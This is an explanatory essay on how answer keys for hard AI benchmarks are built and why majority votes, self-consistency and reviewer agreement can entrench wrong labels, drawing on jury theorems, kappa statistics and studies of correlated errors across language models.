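# Majority vote and self-consistency as labels for the hardest evaluation tasks

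## What a label, a vote and agreement each establish

A benchmark for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Its makers give each question a label, or answer key, which is the answer they treat as correct. A model answers every question, a grader compares each answer with the label, and the score is the share that match. Almost anyone can check the labels on easy questions, but very few people can check them on the hardest ones, which are at the edge of what specialists know. For those questions, the makers often rely on agreement, meaning that several reviewers accepted the answer or several attempts by a model arrived at it. The scores on those questions are meaningful only to the extent that such agreement indicates correctness.

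With N questions, model answers aᵢ and labels yᵢ, the score is

score = (1/N) Σ 1[aᵢ = yᵢ],

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The true answer appears nowhere in the formula. If a label is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point and a model that makes the same mistake as the label gains it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% use exact matching for at least part of the score.

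Using a second model as the grader does not remove the problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 specialists. Its grading model judges only whether an answer matches the key. The model's instructions, printed in the paper, forbid it to solve the question or argue for any other answer.

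### Where labels come from

Most answer keys on frontier benchmarks begin with one expert. For Humanity's Last Exam, a contributor writes the question, the answer and a rationale. People with graduate degrees then review the question one to three times, and in a second round the organisers and a smaller group of trained reviewers approve the best questions. Reviews were estimated to take three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five. Their approval therefore mostly certifies that the question is precise and original and that the answer looks plausible.

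FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, has a more demanding review, in which mathematicians check for correctness. Epoch AI, the research group that made it, once estimated from second reviews that about 1 problem in 20 had an error. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of 350 in total according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026).

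In a vote of annotators, several people answer the same question without seeing one another's replies, and the makers keep the most common answer (the plurality) as the label. That answer may have less than half the votes, as when ten annotators split four, three and three. The method suits questions that many people can answer cheaply. When only a handful of specialists can answer a question, it is hard to find enough voters.

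Models can instead supply the votes by attempting a question many times. *Better, Faster* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, uses a model's most frequent answer as a "pseudo label" when true answers are unavailable. It accepts that some of these labels will be wrong, and reports slightly weaker results with them than with true answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) argues that on difficult questions, correct attempts are rare and wrong ones varied, so the most frequent answer may be wrong and have little support. Its method therefore assigns a positive label only if the leading answer has a large enough share of the attempts and a clear margin over the runner-up.

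Adjudication settles a disputed label by examining reasons and evidence instead of counting votes. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. For each question judged flawed but repairable, two expert teams worked independently, correcting the problem statement, then the solution, then the answer, and noting each change. Models could also propose revisions. A final group of experts chose one version or combined them, and set aside any question that remained ambiguous. Across the whole exam, the project kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. A plain vote has no category for uncertain questions, since one answer nearly always gets the most votes.

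In practice people combine these methods. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared the answer keys for a set of statistics exams with the answers of several models and flagged every question on which at most one model matched the key. People then decided the labels by checking the flagged questions against the original exam materials, which confirmed that two keys were wrong.

A consensus label is a label someone chose or approved because several people or model answers agree on it. The term covers both the most common answer in a vote and a single author's approved answer key, although the two involve different kinds of agreement.

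### Self-consistency

The standard way of polling one model is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced as a way to get better answers. It has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason in writing before it answers.
2. Sample many responses to the same question, with enough randomness that the lines of reasoning differ.
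3. Discard the reasoning, count the final answers and return the most frequent one.

Given m samples with final answers a₁ to aₘ, the method returns the answer a that maximises Σ 1[aᵢ = a]. The paper calls this a majority vote, but an answer needs only a plurality to win.

In one of its examples, Henry takes a 60-mile bicycle trip, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The problem is to find the distance between the stops. When the model chose the most likely next word at each step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled response subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. If these three responses were the whole sample, 25 would win the vote two to one.

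The two correct responses reached the same number by different routes, which illustrates the original rationale for the method. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning, even when varied, agree in their final answers more than incorrect ones do. Correct reasoning converges almost by definition when a question has a single answer. But the claim that wrong reasoning scatters is empirical, and it can fail wherever a question has one tempting mistake. Forgetting the last 15 miles of Henry's trip is such a mistake, and if a model is prone to it, 40 could win the vote by a wide margin.

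On the benchmark questions used in 2022, wrong answers were scattered enough for voting to improve accuracy. "Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" reported that voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its response gave 74.1%, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong responses. The agreement rate, meaning the share of samples that gave the plurality answer, correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K. The paper proposed using this rate to measure the model's uncertainty and suggested that self-consistency could generate training data, roughly as the pseudo labels above do.

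A larger sample gives a better estimate of which answer the model is most likely to produce, but the plurality answer to a given question can still be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that if the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only reinforce the wrong vote.

### Reliability, validity and what agreement can measure

Psychologists who design tests distinguish reliability from validity, and the same distinction applies to labels. Labels are reliable when different raters give the same answer to the same question, and valid when that answer is right. Bean and colleagues apply the term "validity" to whole benchmarks, asking whether a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. For a single label, validity means only that the label is true. Agreement between raters directly measures reliability, but it is evidence of validity only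 under further assumptions.

Raw agreement can even overstate reliability. Imagine two reviewers who each approve 90% of answer keys without reading them. Both approve a given key with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both reject it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree on 82% of keys. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate to expect from two raters who give each answer as often as these do but without any connection between them, then

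κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. For the two careless reviewers, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.82, so kappa is 0.

Kappa removes the agreement that comes from habit. It cannot tell whether the remaining agreement is agreement on the truth. Take two raters answering yes/no questions, each correct with probability r whichever answer is true, and each making mistakes independently of the other. A yes/no question allows only one wrong answer, so they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

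P(agree) = r² + (1 − r)².

The agreement rate r² + (1 − r)² is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 for r = 0.9 and 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 for r = 0.1. An agreement rate of 82% is therefore equally consistent with two raters who are each right 90% of the time and two who are each right 10% of the time. Any agreement rate A above one half has two solutions, r = (1 ± √(2A − 1))/2, equally far from 0.5. Kappa does not distinguish them either. If half the true answers are yes, kappa is (0.82 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.64 in both cases.

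The agreement data fit both 0.9 and 0.1 as the probability that a single voter is correct, so choosing 0.9 means assuming that the raters are competent. That is sensible on ordinary questions, since nobody would hire raters who are wrong nine times in ten, but it can be badly false on questions selected for difficulty. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 5.7% for five open models on the small subset of Humanity's Last Exam with yes/no answers, where guessing would give 50%. The exam's makers had admitted questions because earlier models failed them, which helps to explain the low figure. Two independent voters with that accuracy would still agree on about 89% of questions.

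The same paper contains a cleaner demonstration, using prompts that had no correct answer. Models read 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and had to choose A, B, C or D after each. Several pairs of models made the same choice more often than chance would predict, with correlations as high as 0.35. So even a kappa above zero can reflect a shared tendency among raters that has nothing to do with the question.

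A rater's accuracy may also depend on which answer is true. The two careless reviewers judge 90% of the correct keys correctly but only 10% of the wrong ones, so both solutions of the equation apply to the same pair of people. Suppose half the keys in a batch are wrong. Each reviewer then errs on half the batch. Multiplying the two error rates gives 25% as the share on which both err, but the actual share is 41%, the average of 0.1² and 0.9². *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) identifies this multiplication as a fallacy in earlier work on estimating accuracy without labels. Errors that are independent once the true answer is fixed need not be independent over the whole batch, and counts of agreement alone are not enough to work out the raters' accuracies.

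### Questions with a fact behind them

For some tasks, such as questions of taste or preference, agreement defines the right answer. If the question is which of two replies most users prefer, a large, representative vote of users settles it, because the question is about the users.

The tasks discussed here have factual answers. One sample question from Humanity's Last Exam is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Ornithologists may disagree about the number, but a vote among them would not change how many there are. The exam's review rules exclude subjective questions and questions about what is ethical, and require an objectively correct answer.

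The line between fact and expert opinion is not always sharp. Another sample question asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew "based on the latest research" by four named scholars, so the correct answer depends partly on what those scholars hold. Phan and colleagues also acknowledge that some contributors use multiple choice to ask for the most plausible option, where a perfect answer may not exist. The answer key to either kind of question can still be wrong about the scholarship or about which option the evidence favours, however many reviewers accept it.

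For questions of this kind, approval and voting provide different evidence. A voter produces an answer, while an approver sees the proposed answer first and only has to raise no objection. The instructions for Humanity's Last Exam let reviewers mark a question "unsure", but they also tell reviewers that it is acceptable not to know enough to solve it. People who don't know the answer tend to give scattered answers in a blind vote, but when they are only asked to approve one, their silence can pass for agreement. An error in an approved answer key is therefore direct evidence about how well reviewers catch mistakes, but only indirect evidence about votes, because the same reviewers might not have agreed on the author's mistake if they had answered blind.

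The disagreement rate also depends on how objections are counted. When Phan and colleagues had experts re-examine a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18% with several reviewers and a rebuttal from the question's author. It would have been 25% if they had counted every question to which a single expert objected.

Some audits try to make the reviewer's judgement more independent of the author's. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), which re-examined physics benchmarks, the organisers asked reviewers to outline their own approach to each problem before reading the reference solution. Each problem still had only one such reviewer, who could correct the key, and the project team reviewed what that reviewer submitted.

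## When a vote beats its voters and when it does worse

The mathematics of blind votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who asked in 1785 how likely a majority is to be right. His jury theorem has three premises, given here in modern form:

1. The question has two possible answers, one of them correct.
2. The voters are independent, so that one voter's being right does not change the chance that another is right.
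3. Every voter has the same competence p, the probability of answering correctly, and p is above one half.

If all three hold, the majority's chance of being right rises as pairs of voters join, and it approaches certainty in a very large group. For an odd number n of voters, the majority is right when more than half of them are, which gives a binomial sum:

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

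where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. For p = 0.6, List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate that a majority of 11 voters is right 75.3% of the time and a majority of 101 voters 97.9% of the time. Voters who barely beat a coin gain much more slowly. At p = 0.51, even 1,001 of them reach only 73.7%.

The effect of two extra voters explains why the number one half matters so much. They can change the result only if the first n voters split as evenly as an odd number allows. If the correct side was one vote ahead, both newcomers must be wrong to overturn it. If it was one vote behind, both must be right to rescue it. Subtracting the first probability from the second gives a formula found in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021):

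P(n + 2) − P(n) = (2p − 1) · C(n, (n + 1)/2) · [p(1 − p)]^((n + 1)/2).

Only the factor 2p − 1 can be negative, so when p is below one half, every added pair lowers the majority's accuracy. Pierre-Simon Laplace concluded in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* that if each member of an assembly is more likely than not to err, the majority is probably wrong, and a larger assembly is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

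The last column below gives the chance that two separate juries of the same size reach the same verdict on the same question.

| Voters per jury | Majority right, p = 0.6 | Majority right, p = 0.4 | Two juries agree, either p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 63% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 96% |

As with pairs of raters, the agreement rate is the same whether each voter is right with probability p or 1 − p, so rerunning the vote cannot show whether it does better or worse than its voters.

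Whether a larger majority is more likely to be right depends on the voters' competence. If the winning side is d votes ahead and every voter has a known competence p, the majority is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers with p = 0.7. Their vote is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. With p = 0.3 in the same formula, a larger majority is more likely to be wrong. An 8 to 6 majority is right 15.5% of the time, and an 11 to 3 majority is right about once in 900.

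### More than two possible answers

Many exam questions offer four or five options, and free-form questions may have unlimited wrong answers. List and Goodin proved a version of the theorem for more than two options. If each voter is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one, the correct answer is the most likely plurality winner, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. This can hold even when each voter is right well under half the time. In one of their examples, voters choose the correct option with probability 0.3 and the four wrong ones with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The correct option wins outright 36% of the time with 11 voters, 81% with 101 and 98% with 301.

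If competence stays at 0.3 but mistakes are distributed differently, with a probability of 0.4 on one wrong answer and the remaining 0.3 spread thinly over many others, the correct answer rarely wins. With 101 voters, its chance of winning is only about 11%, by a normal approximation. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives an upper limit on this chance with N voters, exp(−N(√p_wrong − √p_correct)²), which is below 0.1% at N = 1,001.

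With enough samples, a plurality vote returns the most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. The number of samples needed depends on that answer's lead γ over the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that, with K independent samples and A possible answers, the vote returns the most probable one with probability at least 1 − (A − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2), and notes that the proof covers self-consistency. This bound is very conservative. For the five-option example with 301 samples, it guarantees a probability of only 11%, while the true figure is 98%. But the γ² in the exponent is a fair guide to how many more samples a smaller lead requires, since halving the lead roughly quadruples the number needed.

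It helps to have separate names for the two ways of getting a question wrong. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, call them bewilderment and deceptiveness. Bewilderment, η, is the probability that a voter gives one of many scattered wrong answers. Deceptiveness, δ, is the probability that a voter who does not scatter picks the single most attractive wrong answer instead of the correct one. The probabilities of the two leading answers are then

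P(correct) = (1 − η)(1 − δ) and P(attractive wrong answer) = (1 − η)δ.

Guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar is mostly bewildering. Counting the letter r in "strawberry" was deceptive for many language models, though easy for people. As long as no scattered answer overtakes the attractive one, a very large vote is right if δ is below one half and wrong if δ is above it, whatever the value of η. Bewilderment only increases the number of votes needed. In the five-option example, η is 0.5 and δ is 0.4, so a very large vote is right. In the example with one wrong answer at 0.4, η is only 0.3, but δ is 0.57, so a very large vote is wrong.

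### Competence on a particular question

All of these results need the value of p for the specific question being voted on, and a voter's average exam score is a poor substitute. Suppose an exam has 100 yes/no questions, and voters answer each question independently of one another. Every voter has p = 0.8 on 70 of the questions and p = 0.2 on the other 30, perhaps because the obvious line of reasoning on those leads to the wrong answer.

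| Voters | Accuracy on the 70 | Accuracy on the 30 | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 65.8% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 69.5% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Voting raises the total score by eight points, but on the 30 hard questions it loses nearly all of the six correct answers a single voter would be expected to give. Anyone who looks only at the total will miss this loss and conclude that voting works. If the exam's makers later drop the easy questions to make a harder benchmark, they will remove the questions on which voting helped.

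Condorcet's formula can't be applied to the average of 0.62, because the votes are not independent across the whole exam. If one voter is right, the question is more likely to be easy, so the others are more likely to be right too. Someone who ignored this would expect a majority of 101 voters to be right on more than 99% of the questions. The votes are independent on any single question, but p is then either 0.8 or 0.2, and the competence premise fails on the hard questions, where p is 0.2.

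The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes this as a fundamental tension between the two premises. Holding more of the voters' shared circumstances fixed, such as the evidence they all saw, makes independence more plausible but makes it harder to believe that voters are competent in all of those circumstances. The entry's preferred theorem therefore assumes only that competence is more often above one half by any given amount than below it by the same amount, and it no longer implies that a very large group is certain to be right. The majority of such a group is right in all the cases where circumstances favour the truth and in half the cases where they favour neither side. For the exam above, that is 70% of cases.

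Goodin and Estlund (2004) observe in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* that in a large electorate of independent voters, the winning side's share of the vote is close to the probability that each voter chose that side. Different margins on different issues therefore imply that voters' competence differs between those issues, at least if people vote for what they think is true.

Researchers found the same mixture when they began polling language models many times. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fact-check 500 claims by choosing among four verdicts. As the number of calls per claim increased from 2 to 1,000, the vote's accuracy first rose and then fell. On one hard claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so more calls made the wrong verdict more likely to win.

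Their simplest model has two kinds of yes/no question. If half have p = 0.85 and half have p = 0.4, one call is right 62.5% of the time on average and a vote over three calls 64.6%. Accuracy then falls to 62.2% with 11 calls and 51% with 101, and approaches 50% as more are added. The formula for adding two voters explains why accuracy rises and then falls. Its last factor is multiplied by p(1 − p) with each added pair, which is 0.1275 for the easy questions and 0.24 for the hard ones. Accuracy on the easy questions therefore soon almost stops rising, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. In the 70/30 exam both kinds of question have p(1 − p) = 0.16, so the gains and losses shrink at the same rate and overall accuracy never falls.

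Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, showed that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of self-consistency on a benchmark converges to the share of questions whose most probable answer is correct, however many answers are possible. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* measured the effect of voting on individual questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. For two small models, voting lowered accuracy on most questions, although their average scores rose slightly.

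### An argument against voting on the hardest tasks

These results suggest a general case against consensus labels from votes on hard benchmarks:

1. The hardest evaluation tasks are those on which a typical voter has low competence.
2. When competence is low, some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one.
3. When a wrong answer is the most probable one, more independent votes make the label more stable and less often correct.
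4. Therefore, on the hardest tasks, more votes make the label more stable and less often correct.

If a hard task is one that few voters get right, Premise 1 is true almost by definition, but only for the voters who find the task hard. Deceptiveness and bewilderment, as Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues define them, depend on both the question and the voter, and the "strawberry" question shows how much two kinds of voter can differ. Benchmark makers who keep only the questions that current models fail have good reason to expect low competence from those models and closely related ones, but they have not yet learned anything about specialists.

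Premise 2 is the weakest part of the argument. On a yes/no question, it holds automatically if "low" means below one half, but a voter who knows nothing and guesses is still right half the time, so ignorance alone does not make accuracy low. Goodin and Estlund report this as a common reason to doubt that voters could do systematically worse than chance, and answer that they could if they all relied on the same misleading source. Selection can have a similar effect, and may have done so on the yes/no questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where open models did far worse than guessing.

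When a task has many possible answers, a model that is usually wrong often makes scattered mistakes. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, illustrate this with a multi-step problem where a slip at any step changes the final answer. If there are 20 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently, it reaches the correct answer only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). But each wrong answer requires a particular slip, so its probability is at most 0.9¹⁹ × 0.1, or 1.4%. The correct answer is therefore at least nine times as probable as any wrong one. A vote over eight attempts will often find no agreement, but a vote over several hundred would almost certainly be right. This example leaves out systematic errors, as Chen, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, so it describes only one way for a problem to be hard.

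Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers by a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single answer was correct about 27% of the time, and the plurality answer 45% of the time. More than half of the sample was correct on only 20% of the problems. So on about a quarter of the problems, the correct answer won the vote although the model usually got the problem wrong. A rule that discarded every question with p below one half would have lost more than half of the vote's successes.

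There were also plenty of attractive wrong answers in the data for "Simplify, Agree, Distill". Its team had Qwen3-4B, another small model, attempt 29,434 mathematics problems eight times each without its extended reasoning mode. On 9,218 of them, no more than six attempts agreed. Those uncertain problems divide as follows:

- On 28%, no answer had even half of the attempts.
- On about 22%, the leading answer had at least half of the attempts and was wrong.
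- On about 50%, the leading answer had at least half and was correct.

In one case, six of the eight attempts made the same mistake. The paper's totals also imply that the leading answer was wrong on about 7% of the remaining problems, where at least seven attempts agreed. So even on the problems this model found difficult, a usable vote was right more than twice as often as it was wrong. But these problems came from a training set, and nobody had filtered them to keep only those that strong models fail.

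Sometimes the correct answer rarely or never appears among the responses. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions 16 times each, and the majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no way of choosing among those responses could have produced a correct label, whether the mistakes were scattered or not.

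Premise 3 follows mathematically, with one qualification about small votes. In the earlier question, the correct answer has probability 0.3, one wrong answer has 0.4, and the rest are so scattered that they never coincide. If ties are broken at random, a vote over three samples is right 31.5% of the time, slightly more often than a single sample. A small vote helps here because it filters out isolated mistakes, but in larger votes the common wrong answer's lead outweighs this benefit and accuracy falls.

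The independence assumption in premise 3 fits self-consistency well because, once the question and the model's settings are fixed, each sample is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs and found that a problem's success rate hardly changed between them. They estimated that differences between runs produced a correlation of 0.0007 between attempts at the same problem. Separate people or models may share errors, in which case each extra vote adds less than the formulas assume.

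The conclusion therefore holds for hard questions with a dominant wrong answer, but fails for those where the correct answer, however rare, is still the most common. A benchmark maker has to know which kind of question they have to predict whether voting will help, and they can't tell from the vote count. Goodin and Estlund give the example of a large vote that splits 40:30:15:15 over four options. Either the leading option is correct and competence is about 40%, or one of the others is correct and competence is at most 30%.

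Most people would bet on the answer with the most votes, and Goodin and Estlund discuss a "principle of charity" under which we presume that voters are more often right than wrong. That presumption can work well on ordinary tasks. When Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues had 50 copies of Llama-3-70B multiply numbers without showing their work, the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 61% to 88% as the researchers required more agreement. The presumption is much weaker for questions chosen because models failed them, and polling the same voters again would only reproduce the 40:30:15:15 split.

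## Errors that voters share

Bay and Yearick found in their data that repeated samples from one model are nearly independent once the question is fixed. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that one model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali detected no such groups when answers were drawn independently, and found them only when all the questions in one pass over the benchmark shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

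Self-consistency fails mainly on questions where each attempt is unlikely to be right. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, without the passages they referred to. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. The attempts did not influence one another, but on these three questions each had almost no chance of being right.

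Different models, or different people, can also fail for a common reason. Two physicists may have learned the same mistake from one textbook. For language models, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) lists overlapping training data and similar training procedures as possible causes. Habits of thought can also lead to shared errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a study in which people solved everyday reasoning problems, some of which were repeated later. Getting a problem wrong the first time raised the likelihood of getting it wrong again by a factor of 3.84, so the mistakes were not just lapses of attention. The language models in the same study made errors that were highly consistent across models.

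Many models give nearly the same answer each time they are asked the same question, which leaves little randomness to study within a single question. Researchers therefore measure dependence between models across a set of questions, by checking whether the models fail on the same ones.

### What correlated votes are worth

Score each vote 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that n voters all have competence p and that any two votes have correlation ρ. Each vote then has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of votes has covariance ρp(1 − p). Adding these up gives the variance of the share of correct votes, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out:

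variance = p(1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With m independent votes the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, ten voters are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred to 3.26. Adding more voters raises this effective number toward a limit of 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

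This formula covers only the random variation in a vote, and reducing that variation does not remove a bias the voters share. On a yes/no question that each voter is more likely to get wrong than right, reducing the variation makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label short language-inference problems and compared the panel's mix of labels with that of human annotators. They split the panel's squared error into a variable part and the square of its average lean towards particular labels. Averaging over more voters does not remove this lean. Depending on the task, the panel matched the human mix about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels would. Li and colleagues estimated that adding any number of similar models would raise these figures only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

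A high correlation ρ between two voters' results can arise because the same questions are hard for both, as well as because their errors share a cause. In the earlier exam with 70 easy and 30 hard questions, the correlation over the whole exam is 0.32, although the two voters' votes on any single question are independent.

It also matters whether ρ describes votes or errors. Two perfect judges accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one, so their votes correlate perfectly even though they make no errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this problem by computing the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers.

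### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Among 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, where random choice would give 13%.

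Pairs of models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often when both were wrong. Pairs of more accurate models also did, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those similarities. One pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of their joint errors, and the researchers found no public statement linking them. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for scoring the others, models less accurate than that model scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

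Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, reported a similar figure for questions about images. They tested three models on the 1,500 four-option questions in the MMStar benchmark. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. After the researchers shuffled answers between questions, the figure was 26–27%.

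Some agreement on wrong answers is due to chance and has to be subtracted before such errors count as shared. Assuming that models choose among the wrong options at random underestimates this agreement when one option is more tempting than the others. Suppose 80% of wrong answers to a four-option question go to one option and 10% to each of the other two. Two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), more than the 60% that Kim and colleagues found. They acknowledge that some wrong answers may be "closer" to correct and so attract the more accurate models.

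Models may also favour particular answer letters. Ali found that such a preference was the largest pattern across 24 models apart from overall skill, though it came mostly from one small model. Degtiarev and colleagues' shuffle keeps each model's letter preferences, so these cannot explain the drop from 64–74% to 26–27%. But the shuffle separates the answers from each question's tempting options, so those options may explain much of the drop.

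Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built an allowance for accuracy into their measure of similarity. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

similarity = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer when each samples its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. c_exp is the agreement expected by chance between two independent models that each give the correct option their average probability for it and divide the rest equally among the wrong ones. For two models that put 70% on the correct answer to a ten-option question, c_exp is 0.7² + 0.3²/9 = 0.50. An observed agreement of 0.60 would then give a similarity of 0.2.

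"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. On both benchmarks, similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions showed only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. But c_exp, the agreement expected by chance, assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the options and makes no allowance for tempting ones. If the few questions that strong models still miss have more tempting options than other questions, measured similarity would rise for that reason too.

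In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for the pull of tempting options. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, five times each. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. The pair's errors still coincided more often than this baseline predicts. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for the maximum, the excess averaged 0.167 among pairs whose ordinary writing had the most similar patterns and 0.086 among the least similar. The baseline assumes that the two models fail independently, so part of this excess comes from questions that are hard for both.

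Wrong answer keys inflate all these figures, because two models that give the same correct answer to a miskeyed question appear to share an error. In a benchmark of over 12,000 questions, Bradley found seven on which at least 36 of 37 models agreed on an answer marked wrong. In six of the seven, the question or its key was faulty. Auditors therefore use agreement among models to look for wrong keys. On the 160 questions that all 37 models missed, though, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23% to 100%.

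A tempting wrong answer damages a vote equally whether or not the voters have anything else in common. The cause of the error matters when someone tries to fix the panel, because new voters can help if the error comes from the current voters' training, but not if the question misleads nearly everyone.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect of shared errors on actual votes. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.02% expected under independence.

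Kohli also simulated independent voters with the same error rates as the real voters at each of three difficulty levels. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel. Difficulty explained only 7% of this gap, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten levels. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, which may miss questions that are hard only for models. The labels were themselves majority votes of 100 annotators, so some of the panel's unanimous "errors" may be the annotators' mistakes.

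By the same measure, human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Kohli estimated this by drawing ten labels per item at random from the pooled annotations. That procedure treats annotators as interchangeable, so it cannot detect mistakes that a particular group of them makes repeatedly.

### When voters talk to each other

Discussion might correct a wrong majority, since someone who knows better can speak up. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, tested a minimal version with groups of 6 to 24 model agents. Each agent answered a multiple-choice question. In each of three revision rounds, it then saw how many others had chosen each option and answered again.

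Groups of models that started mostly right usually reached a correct consensus, in 71–100% of cases on one benchmark and 94–100% on another. Groups that started mostly wrong reached one in at most 36% of cases, and many settled confidently on a wrong answer. Larger groups did no better, and groups of different models scored below their best member. When a minority started out correct, the others outvoted it at least 71% of the time, though only a few questions fit this case.

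Hu's model of the process puts the tipping point close to where the correct answer stops being the plurality. Let p be the share of agents who start out right and μ the share of the wrong agents who chose the most popular wrong answer. The two leading answers have equal support when p = μ(1 − p), which gives

p = μ / (1 + μ).

Hu measured μ at about 0.61, which puts the tipping point at 38%, or 37% after a small adjustment for the agents' confidence. The groups switched from ending wrong to ending right near that value. Discussion in these groups mostly turned the initial plurality into near-unanimity.

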